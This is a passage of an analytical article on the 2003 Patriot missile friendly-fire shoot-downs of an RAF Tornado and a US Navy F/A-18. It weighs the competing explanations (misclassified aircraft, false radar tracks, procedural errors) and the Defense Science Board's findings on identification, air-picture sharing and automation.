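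The mistake was easy to make. With launchers on standby, a battery in either mode does nothing when a missile track appears, so the ICC could not tell from the lack of a launch which mode was in use. The tactical director had to remember a setting on equipment in other vans. The wording of the order was also unhelpful, because "ready" normally describes a step before a decision, and under the new procedure that step had become the decision itself.

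Commanders were in effect using standby, a control meant for something else, as a safety measure. It kept automatic processing while giving them the pause they wanted, since a person had to act before anything could fire. Semi-automatic mode would also have required a person to act, but by explicitly authorizing a shot at a chosen target. In automatic mode, returning the launchers to ready released them against any track that met the firing conditions.

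The change also left very little time to correct a misunderstanding. If the 2003 software had a preset firing delay like the one in 1987, and the delay ran while launchers were on standby, it could have expired before the order came. No published account gives the setting.

Riggs's sources described the same step in 2004. An officer in the ICC ordered Echo to bring its launchers up to "operate", which "cocked the gun" and started a sequence that ended in an automated launch. Central Command's phrase "launch status" is consistent with this. Hawley's staff had read investigation papers, Central Command had its own inquiry, and Riggs had contacts in the battalion, so their agreement is some evidence that the launchers' status changed. All three accounts probably depend on the memories of the same few soldiers, but those soldiers were well placed to report something as simple as that change.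 The tactical director's intention is less certain, because only Hawley describes it and he does not cite a source.

Before the official findings came out, an Army center for lessons learned recommended operating systems such as Patriot manually instead of on automatic. In the same briefing, which Government Executive described in July 2003, the center warned that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft. The briefing did not explain the individual shoot-downs.

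### A misread aircraft or a false track

The accounts disagree about what the radar had detected. Central Command said two batteries detected White's F/A-18 and mistook it for a missile. Hawley's 2007 report likewise describes the aircraft as "misclassified". In his 2017 essay, however, he writes that there was no missile and that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. In this account, the battery fired a PAC-3 interceptor at an empty point in the sky. As the interceptor approached that point, its own seeker switched on and picked up White's aircraft nearby. Hawley does not explain why his description changed.

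An F/A-18 flies much more slowly than a ballistic missile, and The Washington Post noted that Central Command's summary did not explain how operators could confuse the two. The false-track version offers an explanation. If interference had created a track with the speed and path of a missile, the operators were not misreading the track of a slow aircraft. Hawley's version is also consistent with the use of the PAC-3, which Patriot fired at objects it classified as ballistic missiles. Because the PAC-3 steers itself into its target, it could strike something other than the object its battery meant to hit.

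The crews' reported observations, however, suggest that the computer misclassified real aircraft rather than creating a false track. Riggs's sources said that the ICC display showed one ballistic missile and one unknown object when two F/A-18s were in the area. This would be expected if the computer had labeled White's track a missile and left his wingman's as unknown. A false track in addition to both aircraft should have produced three symbols, unless the software had merged two of them or lost track of one aircraft. The wingman's symbol later changed to a missile too, which also seems more like misclassification than a false track.

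In his last radio calls, White told his wingman that he saw the missiles and that they were tracking him. His father, Dennis White, told CBS News that Navy officials had told him the missiles turned when his son turned. The missiles would have behaved this way whether they were guided at the F/A-18 from the start or their seekers had just found it, so the calls do not show which happened.

The two versions could be partly compatible. Radar reflections from White's aircraft might have helped create a false track close to it, which soldiers could reasonably describe as either a misidentified aircraft or a missile that was not there. Radar data could have settled this, but according to Riggs's sources, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Central Command's formal inquiry deserves more weight on who reported what, because it is the official record of the sequence. It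 did not explain what caused the track, so Hawley's account remains a serious alternative, although it lacks a cited source.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the software misread a real aircraft, better classification criteria or a quick check of its speed might have saved White. If the track was false, its displayed speed could have looked right for a missile, and the crew would have needed another sensor to discover that nothing was there. The Army would also have had to deal with the interference.

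### Violated procedures and a recommended reprimand

A week after the shoot-down, a Senate panel asked General Kadish of the Missile Defense Agency whether human or mechanical error had caused the Patriot incidents. "I think it may be both," he replied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The later findings pointed to both kinds of error but left individual responsibility unclear.

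Central Command found that the soldiers who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures, as American Forces Press Service reported, but that soldiers had violated procedures before launching at White's F/A-18. Hawley writes that an Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. Frushour told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

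These statements can all be true. Hawley reports only the board's recommendation, and someone higher up decides whether to act on it. The review that Abizaid ordered would have been a natural point to drop the reprimand, though nobody has said that this happened. The reprimand may also have gone ahead without Central Command counting it as discipline.

Hawley considers the reprimand unjustified and accuses the board of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that evidence pointed clearly to an outcome once the outcome is known. The board had decided that the tactical director had enough evidence after the launch to terminate the engagement. Hawley replies that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged trust in the system. However, he told the senior officer who led the Army's inquiry that human-factors research supported its conclusions and recommendations.

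There is a reasonable case for the board's conclusion. By Hawley's own account, the tactical director had not meant to fire, so the unexpected launch was itself a warning at the time. Patriot crews can abort a missile in flight, and supervising automatic fire means being prepared to do so. If Riggs's sources were right, Alpha Battery's officers questioned a similar track despite orders to launch. The board also examined evidence that remains classified, and Hawley reports its conclusion without describing that evidence.

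The main difficulty for the board's position is how little time there was to abort. White's father told NBC News that White saw the launch flashes through his night-vision equipment and that the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. He told CBS News it took about four seconds. In that time the tactical director would have had to notice the launch, realize that the order had caused it, doubt a track that two batteries and the ICC had accepted, and get an abort carried out. Aborting was also risky, because if the missile had been real, stopping the interceptors could have left the forward battery and the soldiers around it undefended. Alpha's officers had more time and were deciding before a launch.

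A fair test of the reprimand is whether the board would have recommended it if the track had been a real missile and the interceptors had destroyed it. Failing to abort would then have looked like good judgment, even though the tactical director had seen the same evidence. The test is harder to apply because the recorders were broken, so the board would have had to rely on memory to reconstruct what was on the screens during those few seconds.

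The order to bring the launchers to ready deserves more criticism than the failure to abort. The tactical director gave it before any missile had left, under a procedure meant to provide a second look. It would have been a mistake even if the target had been real, because it fired missiles that the officer had not decided to fire. How much the officer was personally at fault depends on whether anyone had told the ICC crew which mode the batteries were in and had practiced the new procedure with them. The published accounts do not settle either point. The Army board gave a reason for leniency when it called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training, as quoted in Hawley's 2007 report. Dennis White, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible for his son's death.

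## Outside reconstructions: false missile tracks and a systems-safety analysis

Weeks before the invasion, Patriot crews in Kuwait were already seeing nonexistent Iraqi missiles on their screens. In 2017, Hawley attributed the F/A-18's missile track to radar interference. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and longtime critic of Patriot, had proposed a similar explanation in 2004. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, instead accepted the official account of the Tornado shoot-down and asked why so many levels of command had failed to prevent it.

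### False missiles on the screens

Riggs saw the problem of false missile tracks soon after he joined Echo Battery's battalion in Kuwait. Soldiers in its operations center were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the false symbols appeared where there was no aircraft. Soldiers and commanders said they had never seen such tracks before Kuwait, and one officer sent daily reports about them to higher command. Raytheon's on-site trainer could not get the system to reproduce them for practice.

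Riggs is a good witness to what the soldiers saw and said, but he could not establish what caused a track. He is less reliable on the Tornado, which a different unit shot down. He describes the aircraft's symbol as that of a cruise missile in one part of his article and a ballistic missile in another, and neither matches the RAF's finding.

Army reports show that the problem went beyond one battalion. An internal lessons-learned report, which Fort Bliss mistakenly posted online in November 2003, recorded false missile tracks at a battery in Jordan before the war. According to Riggs, the report added that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. CBS News quoted another Army report of "spurious TBMs" at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater". The computers usually corrected these mistakes on their own.

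At least once, a Patriot battery fired at a false track before its crew could override the system. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a Military.com article on Riggs's later reporting, quotes a log of the air battle from about 12 hours before the loss of the Tornado, in which the battery "auto engaged a spurious track". Space Command, which runs the satellites that watch for missile launches, confirmed that the track was false. The crews had no such check from a different kind of sensor when two Patriot radars gave matching results for White's F/A-18.

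The log entry shows that at least one battery was in automatic mode before the Tornado was lost, but not which mode the battery that shot it down was using. The entry also raises a question about the official count. Hawley counts 11 ballistic missile engagements, two of them fratricides. The other nine match the nine Iraqi missiles in the Army's tally, so the count does not include any shot at empty sky.

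People who see many false alarms normally start to demand more evidence before they act. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, an MIT course project, Bertuccelli (2004) asked why crews who knew of a radar problem still put the system in automatic mode. Part of his answer was that missing a real missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Simulators also had not prepared the crews for false tracks. Echo Battery seems to have weighed these risks differently after White's death. According to Riggs's sources, its radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once the next day, while it was out of contact with the ICC. The crew had authority to fire, but their commanders no longer trusted the system and held back.

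### One radar's pulse, another radar's echo

A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return as an echo. It multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result, because the pulse travels out and back. The calculation works only if the echo comes from the radar's own pulse.

Postol proposed that this condition failed when two similar radars in the same operating mode followed one aircraft. The first radar receives its own echo and tracks the aircraft correctly. Slightly later, it also receives a pulse from the second radar that has bounced off the aircraft. It processes this pulse as another echo of its own and places a second object, which Postol called a ghost target, farther away in the same direction. The effect resembles that of a repeater jammer, which deliberately sends false echoes to a radar.

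In his geometry, the ghost appears beyond the aircraft by

shift in range = (speed of light × timing offset + difference in path length) ÷ 2.

The timing offset is how much later the second radar sends its pulse. The difference in path length is how much farther the aircraft is from the second radar than from the first. Suppose the two distances are equal and the second pulse leaves 10 microseconds late. Light travels 3 kilometers in that time, so the ghost appears 1.5 kilometers behind the aircraft. In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late, which puts the ghost 15 kilometers behind the aircraft.

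The software classifies a ghost as a missile only if it also moves like one. A ghost stays on the line of sight from the first radar to the aircraft, so its height and sideways speed increase with its distance from that radar. If the aircraft is 15 kilometers away and the ghost 30, the ghost appears to be twice as high and to move sideways twice as fast. An ordinary jet could therefore produce a track much higher and faster than its own. Postol plotted 25 seconds of such a track and compared it with the path of an Al-Samoud or Al Fatah, two short-range Iraqi missiles. The two paths match only at certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars.

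The geometry does not magnify motion toward the radar, so a ghost cannot approach faster than the aircraft flies if the timing offset stays constant. This makes the F/A-18 shoot-down harder to explain, because the computer had calculated that the supposed missile would land on Echo Battery. A ghost on another battery's radar could have seemed to be heading for Echo. Echo's crew could have seen a ghost approaching faster than the aircraft only if the offset changed from pulse to pulse or their screens showed a track received over the data link.

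Postol, who called his paper an "informed guess", estimated where the batteries were and assumed that their radars could search no closer than three degrees to the horizon. From this he drew the areas in which each battery could illuminate aircraft at 15,000 and 30,000 feet, and showed that two radars' areas could overlap. He also assumed the radars' operating modes and the timing offset. Neighboring radars can use different frequencies or pulse patterns to avoid confusing one another, so the hypothesis works only if two batteries had settings similar enough for one to accept the other's pulses. His drawings show how a ghost could arise, but they don't establish that one did on either night.

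### The Tornado's speed and heading

After the Ministry of Defence published its summary in May 2004, Postol raised a simpler objection in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). He wrote that the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American AGM-88 HARM, the type that the F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar. The HARM flies at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado was subsonic. A HARM one minute from the battery would have been 25 to 30 miles away, but a Tornado only 10 to 15. He wanted the Army to explain how its software had confused the two.

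These distances assume that the crew's one minute was the target's flying time, which the RAF board did not say. The objection holds without them, since an aircraft coming in to land is slower than a HARM at any range. But the classification criteria may also have covered slower weapons, such as drones that home on radars, in which case a subsonic aircraft could have met them.

By September 2004, Postol had studied data in an appendix to the American investigation report. Dawn's *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane*, a news agency story, summarizes his commentary in New Scientist. He argued that the battery had fired at a ghost, a false target probably caused by interference from other Patriot units nearby. The ghost appeared to be heading for a troop camp 15 kilometers to the north. The computer rated it Category 9, too low a threat to mark for engagement, whereas a missile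 heading for the battery would have been Category 1. The crew believed they were under attack and fired anyway. The interceptor found nothing at the ghost's position and homed in on one of the two Tornados.

Postol's reconstruction would also undermine the conclusion, accepted by both Central Command and the RAF board, that the crew fired in self-defense, because a missile heading for a camp 15 kilometers away did not threaten the battery. An automatic launch would be unlikely too, because the computer had not selected the target. Postol criticized the technology and the Pentagon, but his reconstruction makes the crew's actions harder to explain than the RAF's does.

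Postol's evidence is hard to weigh because Dawn does not say where the heading and the threat category came from. In May he had inferred from the RAF summary that the battery's data recorder was not operating, and that there was therefore no reliable information about what the operators saw. If he was right, those details must have come from another unit's records or from a later reconstruction. The RAF board, which had witness statements from US personnel, found that the symbol showed a missile coming directly at the crew. The board's account of a misclassified aircraft is better supported for the Tornado, although Postol's point about speed still needs an answer.

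Postol also argued that the interceptors themselves had a fault. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that a PAC-2 hit the Tornado and a pair of PAC-3s hit White's aircraft. Postol thought that missiles should search only a limited area, and that in both cases they had turned a long way to reach the jets. How surprising this is depends on how far the ghost was from the aircraft. An interceptor aimed at a ghost 1.5 kilometers behind an aircraft would come close to the aircraft anyway, but one aimed at a ghost 15 kilometers behind would not.

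Postol believed that working data links would have saved the Tornado, because other units would have told the battery that its target was false. The F/A-18 shoot-down is a counterexample, because the forward battery had working data links that night and, in his view, also fired at a false target.

### Three possible sources of false tracks

Hawley's statement about the F/A-18 is the best support for Postol's general idea because Hawley had inside knowledge. However, "radar electromagnetic interference" covers more than Postol's mechanism, since a radar can also pick up another transmitter directly, without an aircraft reflecting the signal. Patriot had had this kind of trouble before. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, an Army official admitted in 1992 that electronic noise from various American systems had made Patriots fire at phantom targets in the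 first week of the 1991 war. The report attributes the way the radar processed the noise partly to software flaws.

John Pike, who runs the research group GlobalSecurity.org, offered Riggs an explanation that does not require interference: each radar reports its own track of an aircraft, and the computer mishandles the duplicates. The problem would then lie in correlation, the matching of tracks from different radars. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, had reported similar difficulties in 1995. According to Government Executive, he traced problems in recent tests partly to weapons systems that used different message formats and track-matching methods.

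The three explanations imply different repairs and different predictions. Postol's ghosts appear only when an aircraft is in the beams of two radars. Direct interference could produce a false missile track with no aircraft present. Poor correlation should produce extra tracks when batteries share data, and fewer when a battery works alone. Switching off a neighboring radar and, in a separate test, cutting the data link would have helped considerably to distinguish these explanations. Riggs's sources said that false tracks were still appearing during exercises at Fort Bliss months after the war, so the Army had a chance to run these tests in the United States. The trainer's failure to reproduce the tracks in Kuwait is weak evidence that the problem arises between several radars.

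The official replies addressed none of this. Raytheon referred Riggs to the Army, which told him it could not comment until the investigations were over. In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced software improvements for the "identification, classification and correlation of airborne objects". The word "correlation" suggests that the Army had found something to fix in how tracks were matched, but the announcement does not mention false tracks. Guy Shields, a Raytheon spokesman, told MIT Technology Review by e-mail that two of the main shortfalls, combat identification and situational awareness, went beyond Patriot. He added that only the Army could discuss what it had done.

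The lack of a rebuttal does little to support Postol's hypothesis, because the Army would have had to discuss secret radar settings either to refute it or to confirm it. But the official summaries are incomplete. The Ministry did not say how common false alarms were, and Central Command did not explain what had produced the F/A-18's missile track.

### McCarthy's analysis of the Tornado

McCarthy used a method developed by his supervisor, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Each level of an organization sets limits on the level below and needs reports from it to know whether those limits are holding. Every person in the hierarchy, and every computer that controls something, acts on a picture of the situation. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even when no part has failed. For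 example, a crew who believe that an aircraft is a missile may shoot it down while following every procedure correctly.

The investigator starts with the loss and lists the constraints that should have prevented it, such as "friendly aircraft must be properly identified as friendly". The investigator then moves up the hierarchy, asking at each level who should have enforced the constraints and why that did not happen. Leveson designed the method to avoid the habit of tracing a chain of events back to an operator's mistake and stopping there.

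McCarthy traced the battery's poor air picture and missing Mode 1 codes to the absent data link, which normally carried both. Without the link, the crew would have had to get the codes elsewhere and type them in. The voice relay was too slow to replace the link during a supposed missile attack, so Mode 4 was the only means left of recognizing a friendly aircraft.

The RAF board had criticized the broad missile criteria in Patriot's computer. McCarthy's most consequential claim is that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand, and that the battalion could have sent them by radio. If so, the Army could have fixed the problem in Kuwait without new software, and much of the responsibility shifts from the designers to the commanders. He cited no source for this feature of the console, however, and it needs confirmation. He also wrote that commanders deliberately isolated the battery,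 accepting a poorer air picture to protect the troops at Camp Doha. He could not tell whether the battalion had considered the danger to friendly aircraft.

McCarthy noticed an ambiguity in the British evidence about the transponder. According to the RAF summary, the Rapier unit "did not report the aircraft or log a fault", which could mean that the transponder was working at take-off. McCarthy took it to mean that the check had probably not happened, or that the unit had failed to note the missing reply. If so, the transponder could have been dead from the start of the flight.

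McCarthy criticized the land command for not giving its batteries a complete air picture or warning them of nearby friendly aircraft. He held the air command responsible for the approach procedures that had concerned the RAF board. Each command had liaison staff at the other's headquarters, and McCarthy could not tell why this channel had failed. He also faulted the combined headquarters in Qatar, one level higher, for its policies on IFF checks and on air and ground forces operating close together. He pointed out that this headquarters had authority over both commands and could have required them to coordinate.

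The analysis takes its facts almost entirely from the RAF summary, with some background from the Defense Science Board's. McCarthy interviewed nobody involved and did not consider false tracks. If the battery fired at a false track, narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might not have helped. He also tried to explain why people made their decisions, but often guessed, as when he suggested that the battalion may have expected IFF to be enough. His analysis is thinnest in the step that looks for a gradual drift toward danger. There he named the failed transponder, the missing codes and the missing data link, all recent problems, and did not examine the Army's long move toward missile defense and automatic operation.

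### Recommendations beyond the RAF's

Several of McCarthy's recommendations repeat British ones, including a better cockpit warning and an IFF check after take-off. Others are not among the recommendations Britain published, but the RAF board may have made similar ones in the seven that the Ministry withheld.

| McCarthy's recommendation | Likely effect on the loss of ZG710 |
|---|---|
| Check all IFF modes before take-off, with codes from an independent source | Little, if the power failed after the check |
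| Repeat the IFF check when a new controller takes over, and tell the aircrew if it fails | Large, because the crew could have used the procedures for a lost IFF |
| Set minimum conditions, such as working IFF modes, for a battery to operate alone | Large, but Camp Doha might have lost some of its protection |
| Send missile criteria by other means when the data link is down | Large, if crews could enter them by hand |
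| Train crews to judge classifications for themselves and override the computer | Uncertain, because the crew had a minute at most and little other information |

The rule on operating alone is the most demanding of these because it would sometimes require a commander to leave soldiers less protected from missiles so that aircraft could return safely. A commander might reasonably have refused to follow it in March 2003, when Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at Kuwait. A compromise would have been to let the battery engage ballistic missiles but require outside confirmation before it fired at anything else.

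McCarthy also wanted an investigation into why nobody had reported the Tornado's missing transponder replies during its mission over Iraq and back. The Army lessons-learned briefing that Government Executive described suggests one possible reason, which is that controllers may have been too used to missing replies to notice another. In earlier exercises and tests, so many radars had queried aircraft that the transponders became overloaded, and the share of aircraft that crews could positively identify remained too low.

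## The Defense Science Board task force

The Defense Science Board task force reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war, unlike the accident boards, so it could compare the system's mistakes with the number of aircraft and missiles in the sky. It identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents: aircraft failed to answer IFF queries, there was no shared picture of the airspace, and Patriot operated largely automatically. The American military had seen the IFF failures in many exercises before 2003.

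### The panel and its briefers

Michael Wynne, the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, commissioned the panel in June 2003, SpaceNews reported. It began work in August and finished in June 2004. Its remit, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2003), covered logistics, doctrine, training and personnel management as well as equipment. The panel also had to check that planned Patriot upgrades would include fixes early, and to identify lessons for the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), a successor that American and European firms were developing. The notice did not mention friendly fire, but the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005) lists understanding "the causes of all fratricide incidents" as part of the task.

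The co-chairs were Michael Williams, a retired Marine general at the Logistics Management Institute, and William Delaney of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The Defense Science Board lists eight other members. One came from Lincoln Laboratory, one was a retired Army lieutenant general at General Dynamics, three worked for SAIC, ARES and Davidson Technology, and three were consultants. None listed Raytheon or Lockheed Martin, the makers of Patriot's interceptors, as an employer. The meetings were closed to the public, and most were scheduled for SAIC's offices in Arlington, Virginia.

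Over seven meetings, the panel heard about 40 briefings from the armed services, other agencies and industry. Its February 2004 meeting dealt mainly with identification friend or foe (IFF) and included speakers from the Navy's aviation engineers and the National Security Agency. The range of briefings helped the panel connect the shoot-downs to weaknesses across the whole force.

The panel also depended heavily on the Army office that ran Patriot's development. Mike Eison of that office was the panel's government adviser and gave five of the seven briefings at its first meeting, and a colleague gave a sixth. Eison's topics included Patriot's record against Iraqi missiles, the progress of the friendly-fire investigations and the lessons so far. The office had much of the data but also an interest in how the panel judged its system. The Board's list of briefings includes none from the RAF board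 or the crews who fired.

The program office probably did not steer the findings, since the panel criticized Patriot's software, displays and operating philosophy, although it wrote that two of the three shortfalls went beyond the system. A more serious limit is that the panel acknowledged it often had too little data to determine exact causes. Its findings are therefore stronger on weaknesses in the force than on what happened on either night.

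### Nine missiles engaged

The task force judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". None of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it had to defend caused damage or deaths. Enough other sensors observed eight of the engagements to confirm them as successes, and the ninth was a probable success.

The evidence from other sensors matters because officials had exaggerated Patriot's record before. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that it had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scuds. Congressional investigators later concluded that it had downed no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review. In 2003 Central Command officials said that Patriot had downed at least ten missiles, but the panel later counted nine. Fox News could not find out why the panel's count was lower.

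Patriot had a perfect record against the nine missiles it engaged, but it did not engage 14 other Iraqi missiles. Four of these were out of range and one exploded soon after launch, the Arms Control Association reported. The 32nd Command gave no explicit reason for not engaging the remaining nine, but implied that crews may have ignored at least three because they posed no threat. Patriot also shot down none of Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles.

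Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, argued that the targets had been easy because Iraq fired slower missiles than the Scuds that had troubled Patriot in 1991 (*Patriots Hold Your Applause*, 2003). The task force partly agreed, adding that these missiles did not break up in flight as the Scuds had. But it considered the missiles fairly demanding targets because they had short ranges and the coalition wanted to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

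### Mode 4 and the missing replies

The panel said Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq but did not publish a failure rate. The Army lessons-learned briefing that Government Executive described also reported "low reliability" and "too many points of failure" in electronic identification.

IFF can fail when the battery sends its query, when the aircraft receives it, when the transponder answers or when the battery decodes the reply. The power fault on the Tornado was one such failure. If each step worked 97 percent of the time, more than one query in ten would still fail. The panel criticized Mode 4 as a whole, which includes the ground equipment, whereas SpaceNews wrote that the systems in coalition aircraft had performed poorly.

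White's F/A-18 may have been another case of a missing reply. Larry Lewis, who briefed the task force three times for the Center for Naval Analyses (now CNA), wrote in a 2018 CNA paper that an E-3C, an airborne radar plane, reported White's aircraft and his wingman's as friendly, while Patriot classified both as unknown. Under the 1987 rules, a valid Mode 4 reply would have made them true friends, so Patriot had probably not received one, though Lewis does not say why.

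The panel was "puzzled" that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix". Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, suggested in comments quoted by Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* that the Pentagon had not considered IFF as important as expensive, highly visible programs. Divided responsibility may have made this worse, because the Army owned the batteries that sent the IFF signals, while the Air Force, the Navy and allies owned most of the transponders that had to reply.

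The panel wanted Mode 4 repaired and protections such as safe return corridors added. Lewis counts the planners' decision not to set up such corridors among the choices that preceded White's death. A corridor does not depend on a transponder, so it would have covered a different kind of failure, but it would not have protected an aircraft that the computer had already labeled a missile.

### No shared air picture

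The panel found that Patriot, the AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share a reliable picture of the airspace. It wrote that the communication links, the ability to match tracks and the overall design for sharing information "are simply not there", although people tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged and matched their data. A battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion, and in some cases even that connection was weak.

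Lewis's account of 2 April shows why a link alone is not enough. The E-3C had correctly identified the aircraft, and Patriot had its own track of it. To apply the identification to Patriot's track, the software had to recognize that both tracks were the same aircraft, although different radars had measured its position at slightly different times. The software did not match them, so the friendly identification stayed with the E-3C's track. Lewis adds that the Patriot operator was not monitoring the available information and that the E-3 crew had not worked toward a common picture. White might have survived if either crew had noticed the mismatch.

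Some obstacles may have been rules rather than equipment. In March 2004 Lewis briefed the panel about a ban on moving data in and out of the war zone and about Defense Department regulations that limited track matching. The Board published the briefing's title but not its contents.

Coyle offered two explanations for the poor air picture. He told SpaceNews that commanders seemed to place little importance on Patriot's role, since they had not told its operators which aircraft to expect overhead. He told Government Executive that combining data from many sensors was a hard technical problem. Both may be true, but telling a battery about planned flights would have been much easier than merging radar tracks. The Army briefing's call to make "every effort" to avoid leaving batteries to work alone was a partial remedy that also needed no new technology.

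The Board's public summary does not discuss radar interference or false tracks. This is surprising because the 32nd Command had described a battlefield crowded with electronic signals and thought interference might have contributed to the F/A-18 shoot-down. An officer from the command briefed the panel in October 2003. The classified report may cover the subject. If it does not, the panel missed a problem that better links could make worse by spreading false tracks to more batteries.

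### Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties

The panel criticized Patriot's reliance on automatic operation because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, during which there were nine ballistic missile engagements. That is about 4,600 friendly flights per engagement, which the panel gives as 4,000 to 1. Yet the crews relied on a largely automatic system, "a design that would be needed for heavy missile attacks", and had learned to trust its software.

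The two shoot-downs look rare or frequent depending on the denominator:

2 ÷ 41,000 sorties = one shoot-down per 20,500 sorties

2 ÷ 11 engagements = 18 percent

The result per sortie describes the average danger to a friendly flight. The 18 percent, which Hawley cites as the reason General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory for help, describes how often a Patriot engagement was aimed at the wrong side. A system can leave almost every friendly aircraft alone and still be wrong in nearly one engagement in five, because real missiles are so scarce. In general,

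friendly share of engagements = (sorties × error rate) ÷ (sorties × error rate + missiles engaged).

The table is based on a constant error rate of one in 20,500 and the assumption that Patriot engages every real missile. The numbers for the heavy raids are invented.

| Situation | Missiles | Friendly sorties | Expected friendly aircraft engaged | Friendly share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
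| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 2 | 18% |
| Heavy raids, crowded sky | 200 | 41,000 | 2 | 1% |
| Heavy raids, few friendly flights | 200 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.05% |

A crew that fires whenever the computer reports a missile will almost always be right in the heavy raids, but would be wrong 18 percent of the time in Iraq. The computer's label is more trustworthy in heavy raids, but pilots are no safer, since two aircraft are still lost.

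Heavy raids also leave crews less time to check each track. By the Army's estimate, a crew has roughly 90 seconds to deal with a short-range FROG-7. If examining a track takes ten seconds, a crew facing one missile has 80 seconds left to engage it. When ten missiles arrive together, the checks alone take 100 seconds, so the crew can't examine every missile before it lands. Crews in Iraq had much more time to check because they faced only nine missiles over 30 days.

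To bring the friendly share down to 1 percent in Iraq through better software alone, Patriot's error rate would have had to fall by a factor of 22, to no more than one such error in about 450,000 sorties. Evidence from outside the battery, such as an AWACS identification, offered another way to prevent the remaining errors.

Coyle had made a similar argument to the Los Angeles Times in April 2003. "We ruled the skies in Iraq", he said, so almost any aircraft there was American or British. He concluded that Patriot needed much stricter rules of engagement if it could not tell a missile from an airplane. The panel's figures support him, because the scarcity of enemy targets made hostile aircraft unlikely and also made Patriot's missile labels less reliable.

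The calculation wrongly treats every sortie as equally exposed. The total of 41,404 sorties comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003) and excludes Army helicopter and special operations flights. Tankers and transports flew about 40 percent of these sorties, and fighters, including strike aircraft such as the Tornado, flew about half. Both lost aircraft were in the fighter category, so the rate for that group was about one in 10,000.

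Many aircraft never flew past a Patriot radar, while others flew past several. The panel estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot batteries ran into the millions, so even a very rare failure could be fatal. Sixty batteries each observing 41,000 sorties would make about 2.5 million observations, but the true number was lower because each radar faced a single sector and the batteries were spread over several countries. The panel's point holds even with far fewer observations, because the figure of 18 percent of engagements does not depend on how many there were.

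A crew also judges tracks that already look like missiles, not sorties picked at random, and its other information should change the odds. For example, a satellite warning of a launch a minute earlier makes a ballistic missile much more likely than the average for the war. The odds that an apparent anti-radiation missile was hostile were even lower than the panel's ratio suggests. Iraq reportedly fired none at coalition ground systems, while the Air Force counted 408 American HARMs fired by friendly aircraft. Even a track correctly classified as an anti-radiation missile was therefore probably American.

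Two shoot-downs are too few to measure a rate precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for two in eleven runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The count of eleven is also uncertain, because it leaves out the shot at a false track. One briefing to the panel covered "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which implies at least 15 volleys, although crews may have fired more than one at the same target. The exact percentage matters less than the fact that Patriot's crews fought a different war from the one its designers had prepared for.

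### More control for the operator

The panel wanted the Pentagon to find and fix the Mode 4 problems, improve the shared air picture and change how people operate Patriot. It asked for a protocol that gave operators more oversight and control of major actions, which it expected to require new software, displays and training.

According to the unclassified extracts that Hawley reprints, the panel wanted Patriot to move from a fully automated philosophy toward a "man-in-the-loop" one, in which operators had "awareness and control of engagement processes". It also wanted simulators that could train crews on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

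Awareness matters because a person can be in the loop without making a useful decision. Lewis and Hawley both describe the order that released the missiles on 2 April as a change of status rather than a decision to fire. Operator control would have helped most if the Pentagon had also fixed IFF and the air picture, so that operators had some basis for disagreeing with the computer.

The same arithmetic is a reason to train crews with surprises. If everything labeled a missile in a simulator is a missile, crews learn that the computer's label is always right, and practice strengthens their habit of trusting it. Scenarios in which some missile symbols turn out to be friendly aircraft would teach crews to look for other evidence. The surprises have to be "unbriefed", because a crew that knows a false label is coming will check for it.

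Lewis later argued against relying too much on the person who pulls the trigger. By his count, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the high-intensity fighting in Iraq in 2003, often because people misidentified their own side. He wanted people to exercise judgment earlier, for example when deciding where to put batteries and how aircraft should return, and he wanted crews to consult higher command about engagements. His argument is a useful warning against treating "man-in-the-loop" as a complete remedy, though the panel also asked for return corridors and better information.

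The panel expected MEADS to improve the air picture in the longer term because it would link to other systems and have three radars per battery that covered every direction. Planners intended to add MEADS components to Patriot gradually and complete the transition around 2015. The panel thought this would be difficult and advised keeping Patriot strong in the meantime.

### Heavier attacks in future wars

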